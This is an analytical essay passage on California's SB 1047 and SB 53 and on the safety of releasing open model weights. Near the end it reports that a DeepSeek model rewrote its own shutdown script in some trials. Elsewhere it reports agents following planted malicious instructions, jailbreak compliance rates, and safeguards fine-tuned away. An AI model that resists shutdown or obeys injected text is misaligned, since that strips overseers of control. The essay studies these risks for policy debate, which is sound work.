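The comparison confuses a speed with a total number of operations. A G4 could do roughly a billion operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 10^9 = 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years. An iPhone 14, which can do 15.8 trillion operations a second according to a16z's letter, would need about 200,000 years.

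The mistake seems to start with an earlier question, which gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". Midha correctly described a total in his answer, but he didn't correct the question, and he then accepted the comparison to a G4. The bill did contain one test of speed, in its definition of a computing cluster as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, a hundred billion times as fast as a G4. It required operators of these clusters to check on customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

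The story is based on a real episode. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to certain countries, with the limit set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). When Apple launched the G4 Macintosh in 1999, the computer exceeded the limit for countries such as China and Russia, and Apple made an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. The government soon raised the limit. a16z cites these export controls in its letter, without mentioning the Macintosh, and notes that they would apply to today's smartphones.

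This is a good warning about limits on computing speed, because chips get faster and phones eventually reach speeds that only supercomputers once had. A limit on the total computation used in one training run doesn't start to cover ordinary machines just because they get faster.

### Proof, perjury and prison

Midha said developers would have to show that their models "can't possibly be used" for anything hazardous, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. The May version of the bill came fairly close to requiring this, since developers claiming the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June version required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Wiener told Frazier that he wanted developers to reduce a risk, not eliminate it.

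a16z complained that the bill ruled out certainty without explaining what would be enough. That was a fair criticism, and the first companies to comply would have had to guess. But legislators use "reasonable" all the time, and Calvin pointed out that the later phrase, "reasonable care", came from the ordinary law of negligence, where judges have long experience with it.

The warnings about prison were harder to justify. Midha said no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology. Wiener replied in a public letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made a wrong prediction in good faith would not commit it. He was more critical of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had told founders they could go to jail for failing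 to anticipate misuse. He said a16z's milder claim, that the bill imposed criminal liability in some cases, was misleading.

a16z answered that company officers would be swearing to guesses about unlikely disasters. Lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, and the statements would become useless. This is a good reason not to ask for sworn forecasts, but it doesn't show that an honest mistake would lead to prison. The legislature removed the perjury clause that month anyway. Calvin called the idea that founders would go to prison "pretty wild and inflammatory".

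### Liability for other people's changes

Midha's objection about open release is the most serious of the five. He said the bill would hold developers responsible even when someone else had altered the model, which he compared to "holding car manufacturers liable for every accident" involving a modified car. He predicted that American open-source research would be "completely crushed".

The bill did shift responsibility to anyone who changed a model heavily. But under the June text, the original developer remained responsible if another company fine-tuned the model with less than a quarter of the computing power originally used to train it. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the modification that matters most for safety.

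Calvin gave a hypothetical example in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that it can easily break into critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and releases the weights, but someone cheaply removes the refusals and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should bear some responsibility, because it could have foreseen what would happen. He accepted the comparison with cars up to a point, but said that an engine maker is liable if its engine explodes under foreseeable misuse and a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

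He also stressed that the bill made developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care, not for every harm. The campaign for the bill said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could release the weights of covered models after safety tests. Wiener had exempted them from having to shut down copies they no longer controlled.

All this answers the claim that the bill banned open models, but Calvin admitted that compliance might be harder for open developers. A closed developer who discovers a dangerous ability can monitor customers and fix the safeguards later, while an open developer can do neither, so reasonable care may well mean keeping the weights private. When Frazier asked how an open lab could give reasonable assurance about a foreign user who modified its model, Wiener said he was not a technologist and referred him to people who test models.

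The bill put few open releases at risk. A model would have had to cost more than $100 million, prove capable of helping to cause a catastrophe, and have no safeguards that survived release. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model of that summer, was well below the cost threshold. Start-ups that relied on Meta could reasonably worry about its next models, although Meta later kept a flagship model closed even without such liability. Some people also object on principle. Calvin mentioned the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who, in Calvin's account, sees weights as a long list of numbers that governments should not stop people from publishing. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who also advocates open models, liked the bill.

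### Existing law and who would pay

Wiener and Calvin both said developers could already be sued. If a developer's carelessness helps to cause an injury, the victim may have a claim for negligence, whatever the model's size. a16z replied that contracts between software companies and their users limit such claims. But a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, as Calvin noted about open-source licences, and most victims of a cyberattack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

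a16z was on firmer ground when it said that the bill created new obligations, including audits, safety protocols and penalties. Wiener told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text already allowed a court to act against an imminent threat to public safety, so he made the bill sound narrower than it was.

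Midha thought the cost of all this would favour the largest firms, which have "armies of lawyers and lobbyists". He called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would use it to keep out small ones. Yet Google and Meta opposed it, which Wiener said would be odd if it were designed to benefit them. Calvin estimated the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, which a developer spending $100 million on one model could afford.

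a16z argued that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law, including small start-ups. The final text defines a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the higher thresholds, so a start-up making cheap changes would not have been one. Smaller companies might still have suffered indirectly if fewer large models came out as open weights, and that is a better argument than regulatory capture.

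The two sides also disagreed about whether companies would leave California. Wiener said moving would be pointless because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. a16z replied that the bill's text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders.

### "Zero liability at the model layer"

Midha concluded that "there should be zero liability at the model layer". His three principles for lawmakers were to target misuses rather than models, put AI security ahead of AI safety, and accelerate open source. He used "security" to mean defending against attacks that people were already making, and he dismissed most safety concerns as "science fiction".

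His objections don't support such a broad conclusion. The legislature can rewrite a badly drawn threshold or a vague standard, as it did several times that summer. Taken literally, zero liability would also remove the duties that developers already have under negligence law. a16z was more cautious in its August letter. It opposed the bill and said any regulation should aim at bad outcomes, but it did not ask for developers to be immune.

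### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

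Newsom's second complaint resembles Midha's view that the law should regulate uses. In his first, however, Newsom feared the threshold would cover too few models, while Midha feared it would cover too many. The gains in efficiency support Newsom's concern. Newsom did not mention open source, and he rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

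According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out how to regulate the most powerful models. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the law requires transparency and reports of serious safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties that the attorney general enforces.

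SB 53 places fairly few requirements on developers who release weights. They must publish a transparency report before or when they make a new frontier model available to others (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The framework must cover how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering, wording that leaves them free to publish the weights when they choose. The law does not hold developers responsible for what others later do to the model.

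California therefore did regulate models, but mainly by requiring disclosure. It kept 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. It dropped the $100 million floor and used annual revenue above $500 million to decide which developers are large. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

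## Whether releasing model weights makes AI safer

Guests on *AI + a16z* connected openness with safety in several ways that are easy to confuse. Ian Webster, who founded Promptfoo, wanted open-source tools so that any company could test its AI products. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs Socket, wanted AI to search open-source software for hidden attacks. Supporters of open models also argue that outsiders can examine a model for faults once they have its weights. Only this last argument gives a developer a reason to release a powerful model's weights.

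### Safety tools that work without the weights

In August 2024, Webster told Midha that "the future of AI safety is open source" (Webster and Midha 2024, *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams*). He was talking about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. He said that perhaps five big labs could afford specialists for this, and "the rest of us are left in the dark". Like Midha, who ranked AI security above AI safety, he preferred to discuss present harms rather than existential threats.

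Promptfoo's software tests a customer's system with agents that hold 30,000 conversations with it and try to talk their way past its restrictions, according to the notes to a later a16z episode, *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines*. Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it this way, whether or not its developer has released the weights. OpenAI has since bought Promptfoo, according to SANS's *SEC595*, a security course listing.

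Aboukhadijeh made his argument to Harris and the a16z partner Joel de la Garza in May 2024, in *Securing the Software Supply Chain with LLMs* (Aboukhadijeh, de la Garza and Harris, 2024). He described a process in which simple filters discard most of the code, language models read the rest and flag risky packages, and people check those packages. He admitted that a model was "not as good as a human" at this, but nobody could pay humans to read all open-source code. A closed model can also do the reading. Some companies will prefer an open one because it is cheaper or because they don't want to send private code to a supplier, but they don't need the most powerful model for that.

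He also gave a good reason to doubt that people inspect code just because it's open. In a typical attack, someone adds five lines of code, in plain view, to the end of a file, and they send a user's private settings to the attacker. Socket was finding hundreds of these attacks a week. "And if anyone had looked, they would have seen it," he said, but "literally no one looked." He called "it's open source, so it's safe" a mistaken assumption. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the model either, especially since nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights the way they could read five lines of code.

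### What outsiders have found in open models

Some people do examine open models, and having the weights helps them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes the benefits at length. Some research into how models work internally is impossible through a paid interface. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims and test the model by attacking it with the same tools that criminals would use.

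DeepSeek R1 is a good test of this argument. In the podcast's February 2025 episode, Webster warned about backdoors, jailbreaks and censorship in R1. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security discussed insecure AI-written code and, according to Long and colleagues, traced many of the problems to how developers had trained and aligned the underlying models.

Later tests supported much of this. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the May 2025 update of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read during a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. Tests also confirmed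 the censorship, and CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1.

The evidence on backdoors is less clear. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1's weights itself so that DeepSeek's filters wouldn't affect the results. It reported in November 2025 that the model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time under ordinary conditions, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of political training, not sabotage. The fault matters to anyone using R1 to write software, and outsiders could isolate it because they had the weights.

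Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app over a separate concern, how it handled data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. That concern doesn't apply to someone who runs R1 on their own machine.

A fault found in an open model remains in the copies people already have. The developer can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix works only if users choose to adopt it. They add that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so even a well-meaning company may make the model it downloaded less safe.

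### How much harm a release adds

Percy Liang of Stanford made the best argument for tolerance in the February 2024 panel. He accepted that someone could probably get Llama 2 to provide harmful information, but asked, "Do you shut down Llama 2?" He thought not, because people could find the information elsewhere. The model might let them find it faster, and regulators then had to work out how much risk that added. Zemlin and colleagues also quote his suggestion that rules might work better "downstream", on the spread of disinformation or the manufacture of a weapon, than on the model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models.)

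Researchers call the added harm marginal risk. Liang was one of the authors of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper that appeared the same month and proposed judging open models by it. One way to write it is:

Marginal risk = H(T + M, D₁) − H(T, D₀)

H is the expected harm, T is the set of tools people already have, and M is the new model. D₀ is society's defences without the model and D₁ is its defences with it, which differ because defenders can use the model too.

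Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a year attempt a certain scam, 1% succeed with existing tools, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected annual loss is $1 million. If a new open model raises the success rate to 1.2%, the loss rises to $1.2 million, so the marginal risk is $200,000. If banks also use the model to catch scams earlier and reduce the loss from each one to $80,000, the total falls to $960,000, which is $40,000 less than before the release.

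These numbers are invented, but they show how easily the answer changes. Suppose a better model raises the success rate to 5%, while the banks do no better than before. Losses would then be $4 million, $3 million more than without any model. So Liang may well have been right about Llama 2, but his conclusion wouldn't apply to a model released two years later.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If someone else has already released an equally capable model, the marginal risk of the next one is close to zero. But if ten developers in turn each raise the original 1% success rate by 0.2 percentage points, without helping the banks, each release adds only $200,000 in losses, while the ten together triple the original total. A developer who compares its model only with the best open one available will miss this cumulative increase.

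### The case for holding weights back

Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led an influential paper on the other side of the question, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). It starts from a concern that later came up in the debate over SB 1047, that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. They can't monitor its use, repair every copy, stop others from training the safeguards away or reverse the release.

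Seger and colleagues also challenged the comparison with open-source software. Openness has generally helped software defenders, because outsiders find bugs, programmers fix them and users install the fix. They expected this to work less well for highly capable models. Faults in a model take a lot of research to find and are hard to repair, and someone who wants to exploit an old version has good reason to keep it.

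Developers can't take back weights they have published, so this is a strong argument even for someone who thinks most releases are harmless. If a model has a small but real chance of helping someone kill thousands of people, and a few more months of testing would settle the question, there is good reason to wait, and the developer can still publish the weights afterward. Seger and colleagues didn't want every model closed. They thought the models of 2023 had probably not crossed the most dangerous threshold, but that some later ones would be too risky to release "at least initially".

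Seger was also unimpressed by the claim that releasing weights democratises AI. She told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that spreading a technology is "only good if that's actually going to benefit people". A democratic process might decide against releasing a particular model.

She also helped write the latest full edition of the field's main scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report repeats the concerns about recall, safeguards and monitoring, and concludes that these problems make misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace. But it does not call for an end to releasing weights, and Tse and colleagues cite it for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

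The report's findings on specialised AI tools for biology, which are different from chatbots, are more worrying. Fattahi (2026), summarising the report, highlights its finding that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

### Tests of biological risk

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 in both areas, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

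In biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 update and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. That supports OpenAI's decision, because gpt-oss gave people little that they couldn't already download. But it is also an example of the baseline problem, because the earlier releases made the next one look harmless.

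It was still a better test than most, because OpenAI examined the model that a determined attacker might make, whereas many safety tests examine only the model as its developer ships it. The result doesn't set a firm upper limit, because others may later find better ways to fine-tune the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

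A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this at more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after the main training, the best of which failed after several hundred steps.

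Filtering has limits, though. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They were also small by current standards. Hacking knowledge would be much harder to filter out, because it overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair software.

### Tests of hacking ability

The best public evidence on hacking comes from government testers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The same month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covered the strongest open-weight model then available and reached similar results.

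| Open-weight model | Tester | What it measured | Closed model with a similar result | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
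| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered its tests. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

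In the Socket episode, de la Garza hoped that AI would favour defenders, because attackers have "cost constraints" and a company could put 10,000 intern-level agents to work on its security. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the others, but at that price an attacker can afford to fail many times. Cheap open models help defenders too, so AI may still favour them, but not because attackers can't afford the tools.

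The gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability. That July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and AISI tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI gives K3's score as 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), the top American models averaged 76.2%. In 20 of the tasks, they gained full control over what code the target ran, which K3 never did. So at that point the most dangerous hacking abilities were still only in closed models. These scores don't cover the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot has since released.

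A test of a different danger, loss of control, suggests that a developer's own filters matter. In November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights don't get those filters. This result is in tension with the framework Concordia published the same month, in which Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

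### Staged release and other middle courses

Seger and colleagues recommended several alternatives to full release. With staged release, a developer makes a model available gradually and watches for problems before each step. With structured access, researchers and auditors get deeper access than ordinary customers, but the developer keeps the weights.

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November. It found no strong evidence of misuse, and defenders of openness often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. That criticism is fair, but finding out whether people would misuse the model was worth a nine-month delay.

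A more serious weakness of structured access is that the company decides who gets in. It may turn away researchers who expect to embarrass it, and it can end the arrangement. CrowdStrike could test R1 without DeepSeek's permission because the model's weights are public.

DeepSeek adopted a middle course in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate rules for the company's online services and its downloadable weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its online filters and place it in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control.

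- A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can go out after the usual safety checks.
- A model that matches or beats the best open one, but not the closed frontier, needs further analysis, protective measures and approval.
- A model at the frontier needs documented evidence that it is safely below DeepSeek's red lines, the outcomes it regards as unacceptable.

This is a big change for a company that released R1 with almost no conditions. The lowest tier has the baseline problem, since every strong release raises the threshold that the next model must exceed before anyone examines it closely. The red lines should limit the damage if DeepSeek enforces them. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releases in the upper two tiers. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that its members come from DeepSeek's own departments, with outside experts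 joining when necessary. Liu also doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

Defenders of openness can fairly reply that closed models aren't secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted in its November update that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the company running a closed model also gets ten chances to catch the attacker, so its safeguards don't have to work every time.

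The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so users would download those if American companies kept their weights private. Hedlin (2026) concludes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

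Hedlin's argument is convincing for a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. It doesn't justify being the first to release a model with a dangerous new ability, because the developer then decides when everyone gets that ability. Judging by the July results, an American lab with closed models would probably reach such an ability first. A Chinese developer might match it some months later, and would then have to decide whether to publish the weights.
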